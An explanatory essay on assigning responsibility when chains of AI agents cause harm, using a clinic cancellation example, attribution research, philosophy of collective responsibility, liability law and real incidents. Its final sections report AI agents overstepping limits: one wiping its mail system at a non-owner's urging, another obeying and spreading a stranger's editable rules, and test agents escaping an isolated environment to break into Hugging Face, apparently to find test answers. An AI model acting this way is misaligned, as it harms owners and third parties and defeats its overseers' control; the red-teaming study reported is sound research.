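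Several companies may each hold part of the trace, and text often loses its history when someone copies it into an email or a report. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the words each agent writes. In tests, it matched about 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. With all the agents' names removed, its accuracy was only 21% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method could help show which agent wrote a misleading summary, but not which agent cancelled an appointment, because that action leaves no text to examine.

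A complete record of who delegated to whom could still leave out the source of the clinic's error. The manager instructed the lead agent, which instructed the cancelling subagent, which changed the appointment book. Those instructions relied on information from the matching tool, which gave none of the instructions itself. Investigators would therefore also need to trace where the information went.

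### Do experts agree on the answer?

All these accuracy scores measure agreement with the experts' labels, and the experts were not always sure of those labels. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each of the three experts was uncertain about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they discussed those cases until they agreed.

Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the experts agreed before any discussion. The statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.72 for the choice of agent and 0.64 for the choice of step. The experts agreed much more often than chance would predict, but they reached some of the answers counted as correct only through later discussion.

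*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that there may not always be one answer. After interviews and trial tasks, the researchers hired three experts with five to more than ten years of relevant experience. Each expert independently went through every step of 289 runs, marked the steps that had led to failure, and wrote down why and what the agent should have done instead. The researchers did not ask them to reach a consensus.

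| Experts who marked the step | Share of all marked steps |
| :- | :- |
| All three | 16.2% |
| Two | 27.8% |
| Only one | 56.1% |

Disagreement between pairs of experts was as high as 60%. In and colleagues think this happens because there are often several good ways to do a task. If one expert expects an agent to search the web first and another thinks it could just as well start by writing code, they will find fault with different steps.

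These figures probably exaggerate the problem for anyone who needs to name a single agent. The experts could mark any number of steps, so a strict expert and a lenient one would disagree even if they had the same main culprit in mind. They also had no shared rule for choosing between an original mistake and a failure to catch it. Chen and colleagues gave their experts such a rule and asked for one step, which may be why those experts agreed more.

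However, people who share a rule can agree on which agent was responsible without learning anything about the failure. Liao and colleagues use preset "responsibility-boundary principles" when several corrections would each have rescued a run, for example to choose between the agent that made a plan and the agent that carried it out. A program that follows the same conventions as the experts will score better, but people with other conventions could reasonably reject its answer.

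In and colleagues also argue that language models only seemed bad at failure attribution because earlier tests accepted just one answer. They ran each model several times, ranked the steps by how often it picked each one as the cause, and compared that ranking with the experts'. On Magentic-One's runs, the best single model scored 0.44, well above the 0.13 for a random ranking but far below the 1 for a perfect match. Newer methods also score much higher on the old single-answer test, so some of the earlier models' answers must have been wrong rather than valid alternatives.

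In the clinic case, one expert might think that any program matching medical records must compare addresses, and would blame the matching step. Another might accept a crude match as long as someone checks it before cancelling anything, and would blame the checking subagent or the prompt it received. They could agree on every event in the trace and on what would have prevented the harm, but disagree about what each agent ought to have done.

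### Scoring agents by changing them

Another approach is to change an agent and measure the effect on the system's results, without asking what the agent should have done. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the answer this gives depends heavily on the kind of change.

An agent's effect alongside a group of other agents is the difference between how well the system performs when only the group is changed and how well it performs when the agent is changed too. The agent's score is a weighted average of these differences across all possible groups of the other agents, including the empty group.

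To use the formula, someone has to decide what counts as good performance, how much weight each group gets, and what "changing" an agent means. The least computationally demanding way to weight the groups is to change one agent at a time and leave the others alone. This usually ranks the agents in a similar order to methods that take more computation, but it can go wrong when agents duplicate each other's work. In a test of office tasks, two agents had the same role, so removing either one made little difference, even though the role was useful.

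Lu and colleagues compared four kinds of change: removing the agent, asking a language model to imagine its removal, replacing the model it ran on, and giving it a better prompt. They used entropy to measure how widely each change spread the scores among agents. Entropy is 1 when all agents have scores of equal size and 0 when one agent has the whole score. With four agents, if one has 85% of the total and the others have 5% each, the entropy is about 0.42.

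These are the results for PlanCraft, a planning test based on the game Minecraft:

| How the agents work together | Remove | Imagine removal | Replace model | Improve prompt |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Separately | 0.724 | 0.860 | 0.711 | 0.796 |
| All talk to one another, with no lead agent | 0.713 | 0.808 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Through a lead agent | 0.580 | 0.422 | 0.929 | 0.811 |
| Through a lead agent, and with one another | 0.599 | 0.424 | 0.817 | 0.728 |

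In the two arrangements with a lead agent, removing agents concentrated the scores on a few of them, while replacing their models spread the scores out. Without a lead agent to assign the work and put together an answer, such a system may not function at all, so removing that agent makes it look overwhelmingly important. If the lead agent instead runs on another model, it still does that work, and differences between the other agents become easier to see.

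This does not hold for every team. When there was no lead agent and all the agents talked to one another, replacing models concentrated the scores more than removal did.

The clinic's checking subagent would score very differently depending on whether it was removed or replaced. It approved every cancellation, so removing it from that run would have changed nothing, and its score would be zero. Replacing its model with one that looked up the patients' addresses would have prevented the harm, so its score would be high. Both scores are correct, but the first measures what the subagent contributed and the second measures what a better one could have contributed.

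The kind of change also matters to people who only want to improve the system, because an essential agent may not be the one most worth improving. When Lu and colleagues used removal scores to choose one agent for a better prompt, the systems succeeded on 44.2% of tasks, compared with 48.0% when they chose the agent by measuring the effect of a better prompt directly.

Imagined removal would let investigators ask a model what would have happened without an agent, instead of rerunning the system. But on PlanCraft, the imagined results differed from the real ones in 30% to 52% of cases, usually because the model predicted success when the system actually failed without the agent. Stronger models were not consistently more accurate.

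That finding is also a reason for caution about the search for decisive errors. Deng and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both ask a language model whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed, rather than re-running the system to check. The experts who labelled Who&When also relied on judgement. Imagining one corrected step may be easier than imagining a team without one of its members, but a high score on Who&When mostly shows that a program's answers match the experts' judgement about what would have happened.

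### The medical team

Lu and colleagues also examined MDTeamGPT, a system in which agents act as members of a medical team. They replaced the model behind one agent at a time and measured the effect on the system's answers to two sets of exam questions, one on diagnosis and one on medical ethics.

The two tests ranked the agents in almost opposite orders. Replacing the safety reviewer's model worsened the diagnosis score by 1 percentage point and the ethics score by 8. Replacing the specialist's model made diagnosis slightly worse but improved the ethics score by 6 points. The specialist's original model was therefore a problem only if the hospital cared about ethics.

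The researchers then replaced the models behind the specialist, the triage agent and an agent that reviewed the team's reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 points and diagnostic accuracy stayed the same. When they removed three agents, the ethics score fell by 4.6 points. So an agent's model can lower a team's score even when the team needs an agent in that role.

This result comes from one system answering exam questions, and another replacement model might have produced a different ranking. It still poses a problem for calculating how responsible an agent is from its effect on results, because someone must first decide which results matter. At the clinic, an agent that quickly removed every duplicate would score well on efficiency even if it occasionally cancelled somebody's treatment.

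These scores are also averages over many tasks, so they cannot show what caused a particular patient to miss an appointment. They can show that a certain kind of checking subagent seldom helps, which is useful to the seller.

### From a cause to someone to blame

Failure attribution can show that changing a particular step would probably have prevented a harm, but this is usually true of several steps. Picking one requires a further rule, such as choosing the earliest mistake or the last missed chance to correct it, and the choice of rule depends on what the answer will be used for. A developer may sensibly pick the step that is easiest to fix, but it would be unfair to choose whom to blame that way.

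Suppose the seller could have prevented the harm most easily by adding one instruction to the checking subagent's prompt. That makes the subagent a good place for a fix, but it doesn't mean the subagent was at fault, since it did what its prompt asked. Similarly, when a hospital adds a second signature to a form after an accident, the person who signed first may have done nothing wrong.

The methods also can't identify anything outside the trace. The clinic's trace runs from the manager's request to the message that the duplicates are gone, so it leaves out earlier decisions by the seller and the tool maker. A program that must identify an agent will therefore always identify a piece of software, even if a person made the most important decision months earlier. Connecting that agent to a person is the separate problem of thin identity.

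Whether that person is to blame still depends on what they could control and what they knew. The trace can help establish some of this. For example, if it shows that the lead agent's prompt left out the addresses, investigators know to ask who tested those prompts and how.

Traces from many runs can help more than a trace from one. If failure attribution points to the same missing check at five clinics, the seller can hardly claim it didn't know about the problem when the same thing happens at a sixth.

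## Do shares of responsibility have to add up to a whole?

If investigators work out what everyone in the clinic's case did, people will want to divide the responsibility among the seller, the tool maker and the clinic. This assumes that there is a fixed amount to divide and that every part of it belongs to someone. Several researchers have examined these assumptions mathematically, and their conclusions depend heavily on how they define responsibility.

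### Who could have prevented it, whatever the others did?

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) model decisions in which each party acts once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier parties did. Under their strict definition, a party has counterfactual responsibility for a harm if the harm happened and the party had a choice that would have prevented it, whatever the later parties did. There is a gap when nobody has this responsibility, and diffusion when several parties do. They consider both undesirable. Diffusion can lead people to blame one another in a circle or to leave a problem for somebody else.

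Matthias's gap depends partly on what people could predict, but this one depends only on what they could control.

Suppose the clinic's checking subagent and then its lead agent review the cancellation before it happens. Neither objects, and the patient misses the treatment. Under the definition, who is responsible depends on the rule for stopping a cancellation.

Suppose first that both reviewers must object to stop the cancellation. The checking subagent could not have guaranteed a good outcome, because the lead agent might have stayed silent. The lead agent could not have changed the outcome by objecting, because the checking subagent had already let the cancellation through. Neither is responsible, so there is a gap. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a prisoner on death row who can get clemency only if a state board and the governor both support it. If both refuse and a DNA test later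 shows that the prisoner was innocent, neither could have prevented the execution alone, regardless of who decided first.

If either reviewer can stop the cancellation, both are responsible, just as two factories are both responsible for killing a river's fish if the fish die only when both pollute the river. If only the last reviewer's objection counts, the lead agent alone is responsible.

It would be tempting to choose the last rule, because it always identifies one party. But suppose each reviewer notices 80% of bad cancellations, independently of the other:

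| What it takes to stop a cancellation | Who is responsible if neither objects | Bad cancellations stopped |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Both reviewers object | Neither (a gap) | 64% |
| Either reviewer objects | Both (diffusion) | 96% |
| The last reviewer objects | The lead agent | 80% |

The safest rule is the one with diffusion. (The real figures would probably be closer together, since two agents that run on the same model tend to miss the same mistakes.)

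This conflict extends beyond the example. Jiang and Naumov prove that if a design always leaves exactly one party responsible, then as soon as someone can guarantee a good outcome, that party's choice must decide the outcome. If a later reviewer could still catch the mistake, both would be responsible in some runs. Any real backup check therefore diffuses responsibility, but it would be foolish to remove the check to make an inquiry simpler.

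Counterfactual responsibility is also a poor guide to blame. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car and broke his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision at that point, but the uncle could have by driving on. The definition therefore makes the uncle responsible, not the lorry driver. Most people would want to know why the lorry was following so closely, but the model includes only the choices the two drivers made at the light.

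A model of the clinic that includes only the two reviewers similarly leaves out the seller, who wrote the rule. If the manager were the last reviewer, the manager alone would be responsible, even though the list looked correct. Jiang and Naumov think that, for now, the legal and moral responsibility of AI agents should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers rather than stay with the software.

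### How hard is it to check a design for gaps?

Two reviewers can produce only four combinations of silence and objection, which anyone can check by hand, but 30 reviewers can produce more than a billion. A short logical formula may still describe the rule for stopping a cancellation, so Jiang and Naumov asked how hard it is to find gaps and diffusion from the formula.

A design has no gaps if, *for every* combination of choices that ends in harm, *there is* a party with a choice that would have prevented the harm *for every* set of later choices. Jiang and Naumov proved that checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems with this three-layer pattern. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, so its pattern has only two layers.

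Checking that exactly one party is always responsible is Π₂-complete, which makes it easier than checking that at least one is, even though it means ruling out overlaps as well as gaps. The point about backup checks helps to explain this. Once some party can guarantee a good outcome, the checker only has to confirm that nothing anyone does afterwards can make a difference.

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method can do any of these checks quickly for every design, though many real designs may be easy to check. With AI agents, writing the formula at all is likely to be harder than checking it, because a lead agent can invent its review procedure during the run, and a reviewer can answer with a paragraph of doubts that is neither an objection nor an approval.

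Jiang and Naumov also report an earlier result by Naumov and Jia Tao about decisions made in several steps, where everyone acts simultaneously at each step and can see all the earlier steps. Such a process has no gaps only if it always reaches a step at which one party can single-handedly bring about either outcome. They call this an "elected dictatorship". A manager with the final say over each cancellation is such a dictator.

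### Contributing to a harm that one could not prevent

It is strange that nobody is responsible when both reviewers must object to stop the cancellation and neither does. Either reviewer's silence is enough to let it through. Each escapes responsibility only because the other was silent too, which resembles the excuse Thompson rejects: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have."

Braham and van Hees avoid this result by holding that a party can be responsible for a harm it could not have prevented, as long as it contributed to the harm and could reasonably have avoided contributing.

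Their test for a contribution is the NESS test from legal theory, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act contributed to an outcome if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. For example, three walkers lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger, although two could have managed it. No single walker was indispensable, but any two were enough and no one could have lifted the tree alone. Each walker was therefore a necessary part of a sufficient pair, so all three contributed to the rescue.

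To be responsible, a party must also have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the harm. Braham and van Hees measure this by counting the realistic combinations of the others' actions in which the party's choice would not contribute. They imagine two snipers who both shoot the same victim. The second sniper was certain to fire, so the first could not have saved the victim, but the first is still responsible because he could have held his own fire. By contrast, a driver who hands his car to an armed carjacker contributes to the bank robbery in which the carjacker uses it, but he is not responsible, because nobody could reasonably expect him to risk his life by refusing.

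This removes the gap when both reviewers must object to stop the cancellation. The checking subagent's silence was enough for it to go ahead, and so was the lead agent's. Both are responsible because each contributed and could have avoided contributing by objecting, even though the appointment would still have been lost. Under the other two rules, the answers are the same as Jiang and Naumov's.

The NESS test has the opposite weakness from counterfactual responsibility, because it counts a great many parties as contributors. The compute provider contributed to the cancellation, and it is excused only because refusing to rent out servers would not have been a reasonable way to protect the patient. Braham and van Hees discuss a similar problem, in which a plant dies because a neighbour forgets a promise to water it. The Queen of England did not water it either, so she seems to have contributed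 too. They avoid this result by deciding at the start whose choices to examine, and they admit that this decision already reflects moral expectations. That seems right, but it means their method cannot settle a dispute about whether the model developer's choices should have been examined.

They also assume that everyone knows which combinations of choices lead to which outcomes. The clinic's reviewers did not know that the list had merged two patients. If they had no reason to look up the addresses, no one could have expected them to object to this particular cancellation.

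### When gaps remain

Gaps are less common on this account, even when many people are involved. Braham and van Hees apply it to herders who share a pasture and together ruin it by overgrazing. Although no herder could have saved the pasture alone, each could reasonably have brought fewer cows, so every herder whose cows contributed to the damage is responsible.

They also consider the kind of vote that List and Pettit discuss. A majority of the clinic's three directors votes that each requirement is met, so the clinic buys an AI agent that none of them wanted. Each director could have avoided contributing to the purchase by voting no on every requirement, including those they thought were met. If voting insincerely is acceptable, all three are responsible. If it is not, none of them is, and the gap in responsibility results from the moral rule that directors should vote honestly. That rule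 is more plausible when the directors are there as experts on safety than when they are bargaining over money.

Another kind of gap arises when everyone has a justified but false belief about the situation. Braham and van Hees think this is unusual in committees, but it may be much more common among subagents, which work from what the lead agent sends them and often have no reason to doubt it.

The remaining kind is a failure to coordinate. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and they go to different ones. Neither could have chosen a place with a better chance of success. Similarly, the clinic's agent might tell two subagents to delete one of a patient's two duplicate bookings. If they worked at the same time without seeing each other's choices, they could delete different bookings and leave the patient with none. On Braham and van Hees's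 account, neither subagent would be responsible for this, though we could still ask why the seller let them work without sharing their choices.

A later paper, *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018), proves a limit on procedures that rule out all such gaps. The result applies to decisions with at least three possible outcomes, such as cancelling the earlier appointment, cancelling the later one or keeping both. If a procedure never has a gap and always makes the responsible parties responsible for the same features of the outcome, then it has a dictator, meaning one party who can bring about any of the outcomes alone.

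A shared decision therefore has to allow either gaps or fragmented responsibility. Braham and van Hees illustrate fragmentation with a committee choosing among three candidates for an economics job. Ben and Alice work on social choice theory, and Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair chooses Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for appointing a social choice theorist, but not for appointing a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for appointing a man, but not for appointing a social choice theorist.

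Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than gaps, because a gap could let culpable managers escape blame. Their main worry about fragmentation is that people will argue about whose part was worse. That risk seems acceptable in the clinic's case, where the companies did different things. The theorem shows only that a gap or fragmentation is possible under some combination of choices, not how often either will happen.

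### The Accountability Horizon

Braham and van Hees say who is responsible but not how responsible each party is. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, do deal in amounts, and they argue that in some groups of people and AI agents the shares cannot add up. They think that any legitimate way of assigning responsibility to individuals must meet four requirements:

- Parties have a share only if their actions affected the outcome.
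- No party's share is greater than the probability with which it could foresee the outcome.
- At least one party has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to 1.

They rate each AI's autonomy with four numbers between 0 and 1, but the theorem uses only two. One measures how much the AI acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The product of the two is the AI's "compound autonomy", so an AI that scores 0.9 on both has a compound autonomy of 0.81.

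The theorem concerns loops that include at least one human and one AI. In a loop, each party influences the next, and the last influences the first. For example, the lead agent might send proposed cancellations to the manager in batches, the manager's answers might go to the checking subagent, and its comments might change what the lead agent proposes next. Let *n* be the number of parties in the smallest such loop, and let Λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the lowest compound autonomy of any AI in a loop of this kind. The proof then goes like this:

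1. Some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop, so only they can have a share.
2. Each party knows too little about the AIs to foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so no share can be larger than 1 − Λ.
3. Together, the shares can therefore be at most *n*(1 − Λ).
4. They have to add up to 1, which is possible only if *n*(1 − Λ) is at least 1.

The last condition implies that the scheme fails when Λ > 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. For the loop of three parties, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.8, each party's share can be at most 0.2, so the three shares add up to at most 0.6 and at least 0.4 of the responsibility is left over.

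In one of Tibebu and Shemtaga's invented examples, two AIs help a doctor diagnose and treat patients. The lower compound autonomy is 0.175, far below the threshold. In another, a group of trading agents has a Λ of 0.621, so a modest increase in autonomy would push it over the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that no audit or oversight board could then restore full accountability unless it also made the agents less autonomous.

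### Does the theorem hold?

The theorem requires a loop, which excludes many uses of AI agents. In the original clinic case, the manager gave one instruction and heard back only after the appointment was gone, too late for any response to affect the cancellation. The theorem does not apply to one-way delegation like this, however autonomous the agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that one-way systems can always be governed, which is an odd conclusion when a manager hands over a task and pays no further attention to it.

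The proof itself has a more serious problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that each party has only limited *information* about the outcome, and infer that each can foresee it only with a limited *probability*. This does not follow, because people can often foresee a likely outcome without any special information. Suppose the loop ends in a cancellation nine times out of ten. A manager who knows this, but nothing about what the AIs believe, can foresee a cancellation with a probability of 0.9. The proof limits that probability to at most 0.2 when Λ is 0.8. If the limit were 0.9 for each of the three parties, their shares could easily add up to 1.

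A related formula in an appendix to the paper correctly includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the main proof drops this term. Restoring it would limit the theorem to fairly unlikely outcomes.

The limit on shares, however, causes trouble for unlikely outcomes even when no AI is involved. Suppose a drunk driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone on the way home. If the driver's share of responsibility cannot exceed the probability of the accident, it can be at most 0.0001, and almost all the responsibility is left over. But we don't ordinarily excuse drunk drivers on the grounds that most of them get home safely. We ask whether the driver should have recognised a serious risk, and a risk can be serious even if any one trip is unlikely to cause harm.

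The formula also makes responsibility easier to assign as a loop gets larger. If Λ is 0.8 and the smallest loop has six parties instead of three, the shares can total as much as 1.2, so the theorem no longer prevents them from adding up to 1. But none of the six can foresee more than the original three could, and Thompson's problem of many hands suggests that adding people should usually make it harder to say who is responsible.

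Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups and found no exceptions, but the test could not have revealed a mistake in the proof because their program calculated the leftover responsibility from the theorem's own formula. They say the experiments check only whether the model is internally consistent.

The theorem's requirements reveal a real conflict, although the theorem does not establish that autonomous agents create unassignable responsibility. If people can be responsible only to the extent that they could foresee a harm, their shares need not add up to any particular total. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider requiring only 60% of the responsibility to belong to someone, which three shares of 20% would just satisfy. They regard this as accepting a failure of governance, and think the other 40% really is missing.

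### The "pie fallacy"

Requiring shares of responsibility to add up to 1 treats responsibility like a pie, where one person's slice shrinks as another's grows. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that this is a mistake, now known as the "pie fallacy".

The argument is that how responsible people are for an outcome depends on what they did, what they could have known and how their actions led to it. Another wrongdoer need not change any of these. Suppose that a receptionist and a nurse review the clinic's cancellations, and that a cancellation goes ahead unless both object. Both approve the same bad cancellation without reading it. If the receptionist had been the only reviewer, we would hold the receptionist fully responsible for letting it through. It would be strange to halve that responsibility because the nurse was careless too, since the receptionist behaved just as badly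 and the receptionist's approval was still enough to let the cancellation happen.

Now suppose that the cancellation needed both approvals, so either reviewer could have stopped it. Zimmerman would say that each is still as responsible as a lone reviewer, because every action needs the right circumstances to have its effect, and the colleague's approval was one of those circumstances. Others who reject the pie picture think that each reviewer is somewhat less responsible, because each only partly caused the harm. But they do not think that responsibility has moved from one person to the other. The receptionist's part would have been just as small if a software fault had supplied the second approval instead of the nurse.

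A formula by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern gives a different answer. Each party's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on that party's choice. When both reviewers must object to stop the cancellation, the receptionist's choice matters only if the nurse objects too, so *N* is 1 and each scores 1/2. When either can stop it alone, *N* is 0 and each scores 1.

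This formula assigns people less responsibility when others would have let the harm happen anyway, which is hard to defend as a measure of how much blame a careless reviewer deserves. It may be more useful for deciding where to make improvements, since it gives a high score to anyone who could have prevented the harm alone. Neither use depends on a fixed total, since the two scores add up to 1 under one rule and 2 under the other.

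If shares of responsibility do not have to add up to a whole, the tool maker cannot reduce its own responsibility merely by showing that the seller was careless, though this is a common defence in chains of suppliers. It has to point to something about its own part, such as a clear warning that the seller ignored, or evidence that it could not have known how anyone would use the matches.

The leftover 0.4 also no longer needs explaining. If three parties each made a small, barely foreseeable mistake, each may be slightly responsible, and there need not be any further responsibility elsewhere. The patient may feel that this is far too little for a missed treatment. That is a good reason to make sure somebody compensates the patient, but it does not show that anyone deserves more blame.

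### When each party may owe the whole

Compensation has a fixed total, because the patient should not collect more than the loss. That does not mean each company should owe the patient only a share of the total.

Under joint and several liability, each party legally liable for the same indivisible harm may owe the victim the whole amount. The victim can claim all of it from any one of them, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies this rule to a manufacturer and the maker of a defective component.

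Suppose the patient loses €30,000, and a court finds the seller, the tool maker and the clinic all liable, with shares between themselves of 50%, 30% and 20%. The tool maker then goes bankrupt. If each party owed the patient only its own share, the patient would get €21,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full €30,000 from the seller or the clinic, and those two have to cover the tool maker's €9,000.

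The main argument for this rule is that if one wrongdoer cannot pay, another should bear the loss before an innocent patient does. The main objection is that a party with a small part in the harm may have to pay everyone's share. If the seller went bankrupt as well, the clinic would owe €30,000 for a harm that was only 20% its fault. Some US states compromise by applying the rule only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a certain level.

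Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability as support for requiring shares to add up to 1, since courts do not leave part of an indivisible harm unassigned. But the doctrine fits that requirement badly, because if three parties each owe the whole loss, their debts add up to three times the loss, even though the injured person can collect it only once.

The rule suits chains of AI agents because the patient does not have to prove how much each party contributed. If the companies behind the matching and checking subagents were liable, it would not matter to the patient which subagent made the decisive error. But the patient must still show that at least one company is liable because it broke a duty or sold a defective product.

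When the companies divide the bill among themselves, the shares do have to add up to 100%. Scores for each agent's contribution are a poor way to set the percentages because they change with the kind of intervention the engineers use to measure them. The seller and the tool maker would do better to agree on the division in their contract, before either knows which of them will want to dispute it.

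## Who has answered for harm in actual cases

In early rulings, two courts have held the company that offers an AI system responsible for what the system tells people. Both cases were simpler than the clinic's because one company controlled nearly everything in each. Incidents involving more parties have so far led to apologies, investigations and an undecided lawsuit.

### An airline and its chatbot

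The claimant in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out refunds after the journey. Air Canada refused to pay.

Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate. It also found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had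 to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada ruling gives limited support to the view that whoever delegates to an AI must answer for what it does. The tribunal found the airline negligent, so it did not have to decide whether a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would still be liable. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so if another company had built it, the tribunal did not consider that company's role. Other courts do not have to follow the decision.

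### Google's summaries

A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), went further in a ruling on 28 May 2026. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting summary described the publisher as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions, and linked it to unrelated businesses. The first source listed in the summary was a law firm's warning that did not mention either publisher.

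This is much like the wrong merge at the clinic. Each website may have been accurate about the business it described, and the false statement appeared only when the software combined their information.

The court treated the statements in the AI summary as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence how it worked. It rejected Google's argument that the company was merely displaying other people's information, as a search engine does, and should have to act only when someone pointed out an obvious violation. The summary used its own words and structure, and some of its claims appeared in none of the linked pages. Under the German rule the court applied, a party that directly interferes with someone's rights can be ordered to stop even if it was not at fault.

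Google also argued that readers know they should check such summaries against the links. The court answered that people can be liable for a false statement even if a reader could disprove it with more research. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

The court explicitly worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct falsehoods that took some work to detect. The publishers could not sue the website owners, who had never made the false statements. The court avoided this gap by holding Google responsible without asking whether anyone there deserved blame. That fits Tigard and Goetze's side of the argument better than Matthias's.

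Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. That theory may not extend easily to a chain of companies, because the court relied on Google's control over the AI, and a seller that builds its agent on another company's model has less control than Google did. The ruling is an interim order that allows fines of up to €250,000 for each violation but awards the publishers no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

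In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host, Mark Walters, sued after ChatGPT answered a journalist's question by inventing an accusation of embezzlement against him. A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned its users about errors, the journalist had not believed the answer, and Walters had not shown that he lost anything. Because the ruling had several grounds, it is not yet settled whether a company can rely on its users to catch an AI's mistakes.

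### The agent that wiped its owner's mail

The next case was part of an experiment, so nobody went to court over it. For *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of AI agents misbehave. Each agent had an owner, a rented virtual machine, an email account and access to a shared chat. The agents could run commands on their machines, with no restrictions on which tools they used. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI assistants, and used either Anthropic's Claude Opus or the open model Kimi K2.5.

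One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, sent it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but Natalie kept pressing, and it eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time.

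Ash then wiped the mail software on its own machine, lost access to its email and reported that the secret was gone. But the message was still in the mailbox at the email provider, where Chris saw it. He had to reinstall the mail software by hand.

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault and list five candidates: Natalie, Ash, Chris (who had not set up access controls), the developers of OpenClaw, and the company that trained the model. They leave the question open, noting that psychologists, philosophers and lawyers would approach it differently. They could also have listed the company that rented out the virtual machine, though it had no more reason to suspect anything than the clinic's compute provider did.

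The researchers' uncertainty comes from disagreement about what each party should have done, as it did among the experts who labelled failures in multi-agent systems. Missing records cannot explain the researchers' uncertainty, because they published the conversations.

Thompson's tests still work fairly well here. Outside an experiment, Natalie would deserve much of the blame, because she had been warned that the step was drastic and approved it twice. The people who set up the agent would deserve some too, since they let it wipe its mail without the owner's consent. Ash did stop to ask for confirmation, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend, but it asked the stranger instead of Chris, so the safeguard was not worth much.

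In another of the study's eleven cases, someone who did not own the agent persuaded it to store a link to a "constitution", a set of rules that the person could edit at any time. Without being asked, the agent shared the link with a second agent. The second agent's owner could then have been harmed by instructions from someone they had never dealt with, passed on by an agent they did not control.

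The study cannot show how often such things happen, because its participants were trying to break unfinished software and one success was enough to prove that a weakness existed. The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, no matter how Natalie described the request, and another would not alter stored emails.

### A tool that copied emails

Developers had been using a free tool called postmark-mcp to let their AI agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service. Earlier versions worked as advertised, but in September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an update had added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address.

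The agents did nothing wrong, since they used the tool to send an email and the email arrived. Testing the tool before connecting it would not have revealed the fault, because a later version introduced it. The businesses were in the same position as the careful clinic whose tool maker changes its matching rule overnight.

Postmark warned its customers and said it had not made the program. The developer withdrew the program but gave Koi no explanation. Nobody knows exactly how many emails were copied, or how many of the people who wrote or received them found out.

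This case leaves no responsibility gap, since whoever added the line is plainly to blame if they did it on purpose. But the people affected had never heard of that person, so someone whose invoice or password reset was copied would naturally complain to the business that sent it. That is a reason to make the business answerable even when a supplier is at fault. How much care the business should have taken over updates is a separate question.

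### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious of these incidents happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems, with some of their safeguards turned off. The agents got out of a test environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. They obtained some private data and login details. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

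At first, nobody knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. The company could reconstruct what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it could not tell which model was behind it, a problem known as thin identity. It reported the break-in to the police and published what it knew. OpenAI identified the agents as its own by checking its own systems, and came forward.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
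| :- | :- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage; it later makes repairs and resumes the tests |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
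| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

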